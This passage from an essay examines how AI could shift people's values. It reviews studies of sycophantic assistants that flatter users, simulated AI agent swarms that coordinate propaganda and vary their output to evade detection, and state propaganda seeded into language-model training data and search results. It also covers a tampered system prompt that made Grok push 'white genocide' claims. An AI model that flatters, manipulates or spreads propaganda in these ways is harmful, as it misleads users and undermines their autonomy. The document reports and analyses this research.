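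Trials have mostly measured loneliness and dependence. In 2025, researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. People who used it more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and socialized less with other people. But participants decided how much to use it, so loneliness may have led people to use it more. In shorter experiments, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to a companion chatbot made people feel less lonely.

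These trials don't show whether companions change what people value. Someone who spends every evening with a chatbot that never disagrees might come to expect the same from friends, or might enjoy the conversations without changing what they expect. A person who withdraws from friends hears fewer objections, as in a closed group, but a chatbot can't stop anyone from seeing their friends.

### Whether users can simply leave

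A company could reply that its users like agreement and are free to go elsewhere, and this is partly right. After a bad day, Ana may want comfort rather than an assessment, and she is entitled to it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who, after noticing flattery, stopped having conversations with the assistant and kept it only for practical tasks. Public dislike of sycophancy may also give companies a commercial reason to reduce it.

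But people have to notice flattery before they can leave because of it. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often called the sycophantic model "objective", "fair" or "honest", and trusted it more than the critical one. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues showed that people who ask for criticism may not get it. And if the users who dislike flattery leave, the company loses their thumbs-down ratings, so the remaining ratings could make the next version more sycophantic.

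People's approval in the moment can also differ from their later opinion. In conversations that Claude's users rated, approval fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, such as by sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it. Approval stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them, presumably because they still thought the beliefs were true.

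The objection also leaves out everyone except the user. If an assistant convinces Ana that she has nothing to apologise for, this also harms her grandmother, who can't respond by cancelling an account.

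## How capable AI could strengthen each mechanism

An assistant can make its users more stubborn without anyone intending it. But plenty of people do want to change what others think, and AI could help them do it through feeds, propaganda, coercion and institutional scoring. The argument that influence will grow goes roughly like this:

1. Each older mechanism had limits. Messages cost money to produce, persuaders knew little about their targets, audiences had only so much attention, and somebody had to be willing to do the work.
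2. Capable AI relaxes some of these limits. It writes cheaply in many languages, adapts to what a person has written, and replaces some of the staff.
3. Those were the limits that held influence back.
4. Rival persuaders and public distrust won't grow enough to cancel the gain.
5. So influence over what people believe and value will grow.

There is good evidence for premise 2. Premise 3 is easier to overlook and much less certain, because cheaper leaflets don't help a propagandist who already prints more than anyone reads. Ben Nimmo, who investigated influence campaigns at OpenAI, said in 2024 that AI had increased the volume of content and improved translation, but hadn't solved the problem of reaching people credibly (published by LAist).

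### Feeds that can make their own posts

Feed algorithms used to choose among posts that people had made. If a video of a vegetarian giving in and eating meat at her grandmother's table would hold Ana's attention, the platform had to wait for someone to film one. A platform with a video generator can make one for her. Language models can also analyze the meaning of posts, so the platform can learn more about what holds her attention than it could from her clicks alone. But Ana has no more free time than before, and other apps still compete for it.

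This is mostly a prediction, since the large feed experiments reordered or filtered existing posts. An early study, *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), measured how a language model's edits changed the opinions expressed in people's texts, then simulated a network in which some users always posted the edited version. The more the edits leaned one way, the further the network's average opinion moved in that direction. The network's users were simulated, though, and real users might notice that an edited post no longer expressed what they meant.

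AI could also make social rewards easy to give out, such as praise for anyone who posts what a sponsor likes. Oda, Makovi and colleagues tested a simple version on Reddit in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026). They gave awards to the writers of randomly chosen posts and comments, from either an openly labelled bot or an account that looked human. Neither kind of award made people post more over the next 12 hours. People who heard from the bot that they had won a lottery posted less. The awards came with only a one-line message, so the experiment didn't test what a bot could achieve by befriending someone.

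### Propaganda with fewer writers

During the 2016 American election, employees of Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake Twitter accounts. Their campaign is a useful baseline for judging what AI could add. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

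*Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (OpenAI, October 2026) describes two campaigns that used ChatGPT and got further. In one, Russian operators controlled a supposed research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently didn't know who they were working for. The operators also faked a recording of a water company employee saying that the Bolivian government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government had to deny it. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated this campaign's impact at 5 out of 6, on a scale where few campaigns get above 2.

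The other campaign, from Iran, scored 4. It invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers, but the campaign's own social media comments drew few likes or replies (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

AI saved both groups labour by drafting fake leaked documents, polishing articles and writing pitches to editors. But much of the Russian centre's published research came from its human employees, and the Iranian articles reached readers because real editors accepted them. OpenAI said the campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". Its ratings measure how far a story travelled, not how many people believed it. A rumour about the water supply is also more likely to change beliefs than values.

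Campaigns that relied on volume did worse. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* found that operations built mainly on mass-produced, low-quality AI content got minimal engagement. In OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), typical posts for a fake institute got few views, although some related Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI's cases all come from accounts it caught on its own service, so they may leave out more careful operators and anyone running a model on their own computers.

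### Personas that work together

Researchers worry more about what Schroeder and colleagues call swarms, which are groups of AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities, pursue a shared goal, adapt to people's responses and need little supervision. One operator could then run thousands of accounts that appear to belong to independent people.

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated social network of 50 AI agents. Ten had instructions to promote a political candidate and a hashtag, and the other 40 played ordinary users. When the ten knew who their teammates were, they amplified one another without being told how to coordinate, almost as strongly as when they held regular meetings and voted on strategy. In USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026), one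 of the researchers says that propaganda campaigns coordinated by AI agents are "already technically possible". The simulation supports the claim that agents can coordinate, but it didn't test whether they can persuade people, because it had no human audience.

As the agents coordinated more closely, their posts became more alike and their sharing more synchronised. This might also have made them easier to detect, because platforms look for such similarities to find fake accounts. Schroeder and colleagues expect future swarms to vary their style and timing to avoid detection.

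A swarm could sway people without good arguments by changing what they think everyone else believes. In the earlier example of preference falsification, ten people privately oppose a policy but only one says so, because the second is waiting to hear two others. If a swarm added one convincing fake critic, the second and third people would hear two voices and join in, and everyone else would follow. The fake critic would reveal opinions that people already had. Fake supporters of the policy could also make real critics think they were alone and keep quiet.

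### State propaganda in training data

Propagandists can also try to influence what chatbots tell people, either through the text that developers use to train them or through the web pages that chatbots look up to answer questions.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, found long passages matching Chinese state-scripted or state-curated news in 1.64% of the documents in a public Chinese-language training collection, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. They also further trained a small model on state-scripted articles. After 6,400 examples, its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Commercial models were also more positive about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The researchers think this influence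 has so far been an unintentional by-product of governments distributing their news for free.

Independent publishers have meanwhile started to block the programs that collect web pages. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* that government-controlled outlets, rather than independent public broadcasters, supplied 39% of the state-backed media pages in English web collections in 2013 and 93% in 2025. However, all state-backed media made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025. The share was far higher in some smaller languages, reaching 17.8% in Uyghur.

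Deliberate seeding is harder to demonstrate. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes the Pravda network as a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* tested 416 answers and put the figure at 5%. It criticises NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for grouping answers that repeated a claim together with answers that flagged it as false.

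How often chatbots repeat propaganda depends heavily on the questions they are asked. They cited the Pravda sites almost only when asked about obscure claims that reliable news outlets hadn't covered. Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) focused on such gaps and found that two models repeated contested or false Kremlin-aligned claims in about seven in ten answers. By contrast, Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026) found that leading chatbots repeat Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work suggested, especially on general questions about Ukraine. A propagandist therefore seems to gain most by writing about subjects no one else has covered, which requires no access to training data.

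The language of a question also affects which sources AI assistants cite. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examined 18,263 answers from AI assistants around Latvia's 2026 election. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6% of the time, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The share didn't rise before the election, which suggests that the assistants' ordinary search methods were mainly responsible. An assistant can cite a source without endorsing it, and none of these studies measured what readers came to believe.

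### One edit to Grok

Someone inside an AI company can change a chatbot's answers much more directly than a broadcaster can change its message. The broadcaster needs editors and presenters to go along with the change, but the person at the AI company can edit the system prompt, the standing instructions the chatbot receives before a conversation.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt for Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X. For a few hours, Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes how a baseball podcast asked Grok for a player's statistics, and Grok gave them and then discussed attacks on white farmers. According to SpaceDaily, Grok told one user that its creators had instructed it to address the subject.

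xAI called the change unauthorised and said whoever made it had bypassed the usual review (Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025)). It had given a similar explanation for an incident that February (The Decoder, 2025). It then promised to publish its prompts and set up round-the-clock monitoring.

The case shows that one edit can replace the work of a whole newsroom, but not that the edit persuaded anyone. People noticed it quickly because the result was absurd, and a subtler instruction might have gone unnoticed for months. Subtle influence can be weak, though, since covert arguments for and against basic income barely changed users' views in the eight-week experiment.

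### Watching and punishing

A reform cell needed several men to watch one prisoner, and no government could do that to a whole population. AI could read everyone's messages and pick out critics. Police officers sometimes refuse orders, so AI could also help a ruler who doesn't trust them. Governments would still need people to make arrests, though, and reading messages reveals only what people are willing to write.

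The available evidence suggests that covert influence operations are only partly automated. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked for help editing reports on covert campaigns against critics. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) quotes the company calling the effort "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained", so it evidently still took a lot of work. ChatGPT refused to help the user plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. An AI system can therefore refuse orders too, but its refusal may have little effect because, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes, operators may use several models at different stages.

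Surveillance alone would mostly produce compliance. To convince people, a regime would probably also have to replace the friends it had silenced with someone else they trusted. A friendly chatbot might fill that role for some people, though this is still speculation.

### Scores for things nobody could count

Nguyen argues that institutions count what is easy to record, so their scores leave a lot out. A language model can grade qualities that used to need a human reader, such as the warmth of a phone call or the originality of an essay. This ability could weaken his objection, because a school could give each pupil a measure that suited them. It could also extend scoring to parts of life that weren't scored before. For example, Ana's canteen app might start grading how kindly she talks about food.

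A score has little influence until people have a reason to care about it. Law school rankings changed schools because applicants and donors acted on them. A fake institute described in OpenAI's August 2026 report published a "sovereignty index" that was favourable to Russia and critical of Western countries, but the index seems to have had few readers. Producing an index was already cheap before capable AI, and OpenAI's models didn't write the reports based on this one.

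### A rough calculation

Suppose a company's chatbot has 10 million users in Ana's country, and the company wants them to support a beef subsidy. The total effect is:

net change = (people reached × share exposed × share of those exposed who change sides) − people whom opponents win back

If 10% of the chatbot's 10 million users discuss the subsidy with it, 5% of those change sides, and opponents win back 10,000, the net change is 10,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.05 − 10,000 = 40,000 people. The table changes one input at a time and holds the others fixed.

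| Input | Starting value | Low value → net change | High value → net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reached | 10 million | 5 million → 15,000 | 20 million → 90,000 |
| Share exposed | 10% | 1% → −5,000 | 60% → 290,000 |
| Share of those exposed who change sides | 5% | 2% → 10,000 | 20% → 190,000 |
| People won back | 10,000 | 0 → 50,000 | 50,000 → 0 |

The ranges for exposure and persuasion are loosely based on the campaign chatbots and the basic income experiment, where the covert arguments may not have made anyone switch sides. The other two ranges are guesses.

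Exposure affects the result most because it varies most. But a persuader can't combine the best values from every row, because the values are linked. Covert mentions reach many people but convince few of them (60% × 2% of 10 million is 120,000), while invitations to an open debate reach few people but convince a larger share (1% × 20% of 10 million is 20,000). Most of the effect would also fade. If it shrank as much as the effect in the British experiments did after ten months, the original 50,000 converts would fall to about 7,400.

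This counts against the simplest version of premise 3. AI makes messages easier to send, but an outsider with a thousand fake accounts still has to get people to read what they post. A company whose assistant people already consult has much less of this problem.

### Drift and lock-in

Some of the more serious arguments concern changes over decades. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that culture has served people tolerably well partly because it depended on them to create it and pass it on. People chose which songs and ideas to teach their children, so ideas that ruined everyone who held them tended to die out. AI systems can now write and recommend songs, and they increasingly read and summarise text for one another. Without anyone planning it, ideas could then spread because they suit these systems or the companies running them, even if they are bad for people.

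One objection is that human selection was never very reliable, as Nazi schooling showed, and that people still decide what to watch. But the argument depends only on their influence weakening, which could happen so slowly that nobody objects. The simulation of AI-edited posts shows how a small bias could spread through a network, but it can't show that whole cultures will drift, or how quickly.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill worries that advanced AI could keep a society's values from changing. Values have kept changing partly because rulers die and their successors disagree with them. An advanced AI system could keep the same goals indefinitely, and its owner could make exact copies. Whoever controlled such systems early on might therefore lock in a society's values, including mistaken ones, for a very long time. They would need lasting control over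 the systems most people rely on, but several companies currently compete and often replace their models.

### What might hold influence back

Competition between persuaders helps only if the other side can also pay for persuasion. A beef producers' association and a supermarket chain selling lentils can both buy AI persuasion, but cattle can't buy it to defend their own interests. Distrust may protect people from fake accounts, and Schroeder and colleagues see signs of growing scepticism towards unverified content. But people who stop believing strangers online will also ignore honest ones, and some propagandists may be happy for people to discover their bots if this spreads confusion.

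AI can also help people understand those they disagree with. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), some participants talked to an AI system that spoke for the other political party, while others had a polite chat about something else or played a game. The political conversations reduced partisan hostility.

*An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues, 2026) reports a preliminary experiment in which participants in small networks chose and revised statements on a divisive topic over eight rounds. Networks that were half human and half AI ended up less polarised than all-human or all-AI ones. People may have become more open to each other's views, or the AI participants may have drawn everyone towards the same opinion, which would be closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

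### What the companies have committed to

AI companies publish safety frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and the precautions they will take if a model has them. They have disagreed about whether to include manipulation. OpenAI originally included persuasion in its Preparedness Framework but removed it in April 2025, saying it would handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour and its restrictions on political campaigning. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic acknowledged the risk of highly persuasive models but said the ability wasn't understood well enough to include in its commitments.

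By contrast, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. It covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, likely causing severe harm. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires companies that sign its safety chapter to assess the risk of harmful manipulation.

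This kind of threshold suits a model that could swing an election. It would be harder to apply to an assistant that, over ten years, made millions of people slightly fonder of one way of living, because a test of any single conversation would show almost no effect.

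## When a change of values is legitimate

A company that could measure such a slow change in its users would still have to decide whether the change was objectionable. An outside cause alone doesn't make it objectionable. Copp (2007), in *Autonomy and the Social Construction of Values*, argues that without the influence of family, friends and culture, people might have no values at all. A change of values is legitimate if it came about in a way that gives the person, and others, reason to respect it. Philosophers have proposed several tests for legitimacy, and each has trouble with some ordinary cases.

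### Wants that producers create

The economist Galbraith (1958) argued in *The Dependence Effect* that people's wants don't justify producing ever more goods in rich countries, as other economists claimed, if production also creates those wants. It can do so through advertising, or because people want what their neighbours have just bought. He imagined a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware or chamber pots. Finding him a shirt makes sense if he can't help having demons, but he might be better off with fewer of them if he cultivated them himself and his efforts to satisfy them only stir them up.

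Galbraith also claimed more broadly that a want can be urgent only if it is "original with" the person who has it. The economist Friedrich Hayek attacked this claim in *The ‘Non Sequitur’ of the ‘Dependence Effect’* (1961). He agreed that most wants come from living among other people, and thought the only innate ones were probably for food, shelter and sex. But he argued that nobody wanted novels until someone had written them, and that his own taste for Jane Austen came from others. Schools teach such tastes on purpose, and if Galbraith were right, a pupil's love of poetry would be unimportant because a teacher had produced it.

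Hayek's example of literature refutes Galbraith's broader claim that a want can't be urgent unless it originates with the person who has it. But Galbraith is still right that a producer who creates a want can't justify creating it just by satisfying it. A teacher who gives pupils a taste for poetry also needs another reason, such as that poetry helps them notice things they would have missed.

Hayek also thought that no producer could determine what people want, because each competes with many others and consumers learn from one another. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could. His defence therefore depends on people being exposed to many influences. It works for breakfast cereal but not for a reform cell, and it would work less well for an assistant that had become its users' main adviser.

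### Five people whose values changed

Any criterion should give sensible answers about familiar cases:

- **Education:** A teacher gets a bored pupil to love novels.
- **Religious conversion:** A man with no religion goes to church with a friend, and a year later he puts God before his career.
- **Parenthood:** A woman who cared most about her work has a son and now cares most about him.
- **Recovery from addiction:** A man who put heroin before everything goes through treatment and comes to put his daughter first.
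- **Indoctrination:** A boy attends Indoctrination High, an imaginary school in Garnett (2015), in *Freedom and Indoctrination*. It teaches its values as final truths, and he never questions them.

Most people would object only to the indoctrination, provided that nobody had deceived or threatened the convert.

### Asking the earlier self or the later one

One possible test is whether the person would have approved of the change beforehand. The philosopher Derek Parfit describes a case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that makes this test attractive. A young Russian nobleman will inherit large estates, and as a socialist he means to give the land to the peasants. He expects to become more conservative with age, so he signs a document that will give the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he begs her. When he reaches middle age and does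 beg her, it seems at least reasonable for her to think that she owes the promise to the young man and that the older one can't release her from it.

But suppose the young nobleman had despised the peasants and made his wife promise never to let him help them. If he grew kinder, few people would want her to keep that promise. So people may sympathize with the young nobleman in the original story because his ideals were good, not because he held them first.

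Requiring the earlier self's approval would also rule out legitimate changes. The pupil thought novels were boring, the convert might have been appalled at the idea of converting, and many addicts refuse treatment. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people can't know what parenthood will be like, or how it will change what they care about, until they experience it. The mother's earlier self was therefore a poor judge of the change. Agnes Callard, another philosopher, argues that people can aspire to a value they only dimly understand, as when someone who finds jazz dull keeps going to concerts because she suspects she is missing something. This solves only part of the problem, because it covers a curious churchgoer but not a pupil in a compulsory class. Under the initial-reward objective, an AI system would always defer to the earlier self.

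Asking the later self has the opposite fault. All five people now approve of how they changed, including the graduate of Indoctrination High.

Later approval is evidence that a change was good only if people would have been less likely to approve of a bad one. Suppose an ordinary course has a 50% chance of being good for a student. If 90% of students approve of a good course and 40% approve of a bad one, a student's approval raises the probability that the course was good:

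0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 69%

Now suppose that a school also teaches its pupils to approve of it, and 99% do, whether it has helped or harmed them. Their approval is then no evidence either way, so the probability that the school was good stays at 50%. The same problem arises if an AI system changes its users and the company then asks them whether they are satisfied.

### Approving of one's own desires

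The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed looking at the structure of a person's desires instead of their timing. An addict may have a first-order desire for heroin and a second-order desire not to want it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), Frankfurt thought that people act freely when they wholeheartedly want to be moved by the desire that moves them.

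This explains why recovery can feel like getting one's life back. If the man had always hated his craving, treatment gave him the will he wanted. But if he had been content to be an addict, the craving was his own by Frankfurt's standard, and it is hard to explain why losing it freed him.

Others can also shape a person's second-order desires, so it seems necessary to ask whether she approves of her approval, and then whether she approves of that, and so on. Frankfurt later tried to stop this regress by requiring only that people be satisfied with their motives, meaning that they feel no restlessness or resistance (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to Personal Autonomy*). But indoctrination could also produce people who are satisfied in this way.

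The philosopher Alfred Mele illustrates the difficulty with two academics. Ann works extremely hard at philosophy because of values she developed over many years. Beth is just as talented but has other interests. Their dean wants more publications, so he has brainwashers copy Ann's values into Beth overnight without her knowledge. Beth wakes up devoted to philosophy, reflects on this and wholeheartedly approves. Both now have the same relevant values and approve of them in the same way, yet only Ann's seem to be really her own.

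Frankfurt appears to accept that how the two women got their values makes no difference. David Shoemaker instead argues that victims of mind control can't reflect critically on the values their controllers implanted. Weimer points out in *Beyond History* (2009) that the brainwashers needn't remove that ability. They could make the new values so central to Beth's identity that she uses them to judge everything else and seldom thinks to question them.

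### Learning how a value came about

If Ann and Beth differ only in their past, a criterion that separates them has to take the past into account. John Christman's criterion is whether a person would reject a desire after reflecting, at least fairly rationally, on how she came to have it. The novel reader probably wouldn't mind learning that his teacher had planned the change in him. The mother might love her son no less after learning that hormones and sleepless nights helped attach her to him. Someone who discovered that his school had chosen his lessons to prepare him for a war might well reject the desires those lessons gave him.

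Weimer objects that people respond to their history with the values they have now, so someone who learns that his values were manipulated might be grateful. If Beth found the dean's instructions to brainwash her into devotion to philosophy, that devotion might lead her to thank him.

Mele avoids this by judging how a person acquired a value. Roughly, a value isn't authentically her own if she acquired it in a way that bypassed her ability to assess and revise her values, and she can't get rid of it. His full definition makes an exception for people who arranged the bypassing themselves, such as a smoker who hires a hypnotist.

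A good history isn't always enough, however. In another of Mele's cases, an addiction specialist called Alice carefully decides to become addicted to heroin so that she can study the experience. She later concludes that the experiment is too dangerous, but can no longer stop wanting the drug. She no longer governs the desire, even though she chose it freely. Mele suggested that people govern a desire only if they can shed it or don't rationally judge that shedding it would be best. The mother meets this condition even if she could never stop loving her son, because she has no wish to stop. Mele left the condition out of his later theory, but Weimer argues that a theory of autonomy needs something like it.

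### The fox and the grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences. He contrasted the fox, whose opinion of the grapes changed without his noticing why, with someone who deliberately trains herself to want what she can have. He called such training character planning.

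Ben Colburn gives a similar reason for distrusting such preferences. According to *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022), he holds that unconscious influences interfere with autonomy because people can't correctly understand why they have the resulting preferences. If the fox realised that he called the grapes sour only because he couldn't reach them, he would probably stop believing they were sour.

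But giving up on the impossible is often wise. Suppose a pianist loses the use of one hand, takes up composing and comes to prefer it. She knows why she changed and is glad she did. Donald Bruckner defended preferences like hers in 2009, arguing that an adaptive preference can be fully rational and worth pursuing if the person endorses it on reflection.

Endorsement is less reassuring when other people have restricted the options. A woman whose community never educates girls may sincerely say that she doesn't want to go to school. Some philosophers argue that nobody is autonomous under such constraints, even if they endorse them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this position can deny autonomy to people just because they chose a life that the philosopher dislikes, such as joining a strict religious order.

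It may be better to separate how to treat the woman from how to judge her community. Her neighbours can respect her decision to stay at home. But the elders who closed the school can't cite her contentment in their defence, just as Galbraith's producers couldn't cite the wants they had created. The students in Beijing who ignored foreign news until researchers paid them to read it suggest a practical test: make the option available and see whether people still don't want it.

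### Staying open to reasons

Another approach replaces approval with the ability to recognise reasons and revise one's values in response. In Susan Wolf's version, a responsible person must be able to form, assess and revise her values through an appreciation of "the True and the Good". This criterion deals best with indoctrination. Garnett compares Indoctrination High with Enlightened College, where teachers present claims as provisional and train pupils to criticise them. Because teachers at the college can't reliably predict what their pupils will eventually believe, the pupils are freer of their teachers' control.

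Religious conversion is harder to judge, because believers and atheists disagree about whether there is a God to respond to. The mother's love didn't begin as a conclusion from evidence either, but she can still recognise reasons to let her son make his own mistakes.

| Criterion | Education | Conversion | Parenthood | Recovery | Indoctrination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The earlier self would approve | Often not | Often not | Can't judge in advance | Only if he wanted to quit | Often had no view |
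| The later self approves | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Wholehearted second-order approval | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| No rejection once the history is known | Usually passes | Passes unless someone tricked him | Usually passes | Usually passes | May pass |
| Responsiveness to reasons | Yes | Disputed | Partly | Yes | No |

Garnett doesn't think that rational methods are always acceptable, or non-rational ones always wrong. A believer may care more about keeping her faith than about following the evidence, and forcing her to listen to good arguments for atheism would subject her to someone else's will. A smoker who hires a hypnotist isn't subject to a foreign will, because he wants the hypnotist to succeed. Garnett's test is whether the person understands, or could understand, what the other is trying to do and by what means, and wouldn't reject it. (That acceptance must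 not itself come from subjection to someone's will, so the regress that troubled Frankfurt is still a danger.)

Garnett thinks that when a person would reject someone's influence, three things determine how far it puts her under their control: how strongly she would object, how much the influence raises the chance of the intended result, and how specific that result is. For example, getting her to stay in her room is more controlling than getting her to stay in the country.

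Openness to reasons is also an incomplete test of whether a change of values is legitimate. Human indoctrinators have to close people's minds because they can't predict what an open mind will conclude. Garnett argues that a manipulator with superhuman powers of prediction wouldn't need to. It could arrange matters so that people stayed reflective and willing to revise their views, but revised them as it wished. Garnett was describing imaginary beings and thought that in the real world such control probably required making people's attitudes rigid. No current AI system can predict a person's reflections over years, but as prediction improves, a person's openness to reasons becomes weaker evidence that their values changed legitimately.

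### The value change problem

Nora Ammann, an AI researcher, applied these questions to AI in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of online posts, and in the workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*. Her argument has three premises:

1. Human values are malleable. People revise them throughout their lives, and parenthood and aspiration are among her examples.
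2. Some changes of values are legitimate and others aren't. Someone can come to love jazz by going to concerts with a friend or through a cult's psychological techniques and drugs. The result is the same in both cases, so any objection must be to the process.
3. AI systems can affect how people's values change, and this ability is growing.

Ammann concludes that the designers of AI systems have two duties. Their systems must not cause illegitimate changes, and must not prevent legitimate ones.

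The second duty is easy to overlook because leaving people's values alone sounds safe. Ammann gives the example of an assistant that helps a man choose a new hobby. If it suggests only hobbies that fit his existing values, he may never find one that would change what he cares about. Similarly, a program that screens job applications by a firm's existing criteria will reject unusual candidates who might have shown the firm that those criteria were wrong. She connects this to Nguyen's work on simplified measures. She also argues that people have often been wrong about what matters, so they have good reason to protect their ability to change their minds.

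Some readers rejected the first premise. They argued that only instrumental values change, such as opinions about how to organise society, and that people should want to preserve their fundamental values. If the mother always valued love, for instance, her son only gave her a new way to pursue it. The reply is that people's values rarely form such a tidy hierarchy, and a fundamental value vague enough to survive every change would give people very little help in deciding how to live.

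Applying her second premise requires a way to tell the cases apart. Ammann suggests using the person's degree of self-determination, which includes being able to slow, stop or redirect the change while it is happening. The concertgoer could have stayed at home at any time, whereas the cult set out to weaken its members' ability to leave. Someone who becomes obsessed with jazz because a feed kept showing him videos falls in between. He could have closed the app, but he hadn't been looking for jazz, and the company profited from his watching. Ana's barbecue videos are also an in-between case.

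The criterion faces several objections:

- People can freely start something without knowing where it leads. Someone might choose to take an antidepressant and find that a rare side effect has altered what she cares about.
- A series of free choices can end somewhere terrible. Imagine a pill that pays a million dollars and makes whoever takes it 1% more murderous. Each pill makes the next one easier to accept.
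- Some good changes can't be stopped halfway. A woman can't try having a child for six months, yet she may approve of the change both before and after it.
- Children don't direct their own upbringing, so the criterion needs something extra to separate good parenting from bad.
- People steer by values they already have, and they can't have chosen all of those.

Ammann presents self-determination as a starting point and names parenting and education as cases for further work. The objections are weaker if self-determination is a matter of degree and one consideration among several. But then self-determination alone can't settle the hard cases, including the feed, which is one of those designers most need to settle.

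### Preferences about preferences

Franklin and colleagues distinguish preference change in general from permissible preference change and from manipulation. To tell them apart, they look at two kinds of preferences people have about their own preferences. A meta-preference is about what one's preferences should be, as when someone wishes she didn't have a racist instinct. A preference-change preference is about how those preferences form. For example, Ana might be happy to become fonder of barbecue through friends, but not through a program that profits from it. On Colburn's account, which they discuss, learning and character planning are acceptable, while manipulation and induced addiction aren't.

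This handles the case of the hired hypnotist easily, and it doesn't require anyone to decide whether barbecue is good. But most people have never thought about how a feed should affect them, so they may have no meta-preference to consult. Ammann's criterion would still apply, because we could ask whether Ana was able to stop. Meta-preferences are also as open to influence as any other preferences. An assistant that persuaded Ana to trust its judgement would make its later influence more acceptable to her. Franklin and colleagues call their framework preliminary and say that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary one.

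*Constructive Alignment*, the 2026 paper that criticised ParetoUD, asks for more than approval. It says that as people's values change, they should remain coherent, grounded in knowledge and endorsed on reflection, and that AI influence should stay within limits that guard against manipulation. It also notes that societies already accept some deliberate shaping of preferences, including moral education and anti-smoking campaigns. A ban on all influence would therefore be much stricter than the standards people apply to one another.

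### Comparing chatbots with deliberative polls

Researchers can't easily measure self-determination or reflective endorsement. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) approaches them indirectly, by finding a process that most people consider fair and checking whether AI conversations move opinions in the same direction as that process does.

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll in the 1980s to learn what the public would think if it had time to consider an issue properly. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing material, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again.

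Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American polls from 2019 to 2023, on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and chatbot design. They randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to one of six AI models and one of 12 topics. Three-quarters discussed their topic with the model, for about ten minutes on average, and the rest chatted about travel. The researchers did not instruct the models to persuade anyone.

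About 44% of those who discussed a proposal said the conversation had changed their views. On a 0-to-10 scale, individual answers moved an average of 0.94 points on the political questions and 1.30 on the chatbot questions, counting movements in either direction. Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain it in the AI conversations. This link was statistically significant for both sets of questions, and the researchers found no sign of it among people who had talked about travel. The six models had similar effects, although participants rated some much more enjoyable and convincing than others.

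The conversations differed from the polls in one important way:

| Measure, in points on the 0–10 scale | Deliberative polls | AI conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the spread of opinions (SD) | −0.13 | +0.11 on political questions, +0.10 on chatbot questions |
| Change in the gap between Democrats and Republicans | −0.31 | +0.03, no detectable change |

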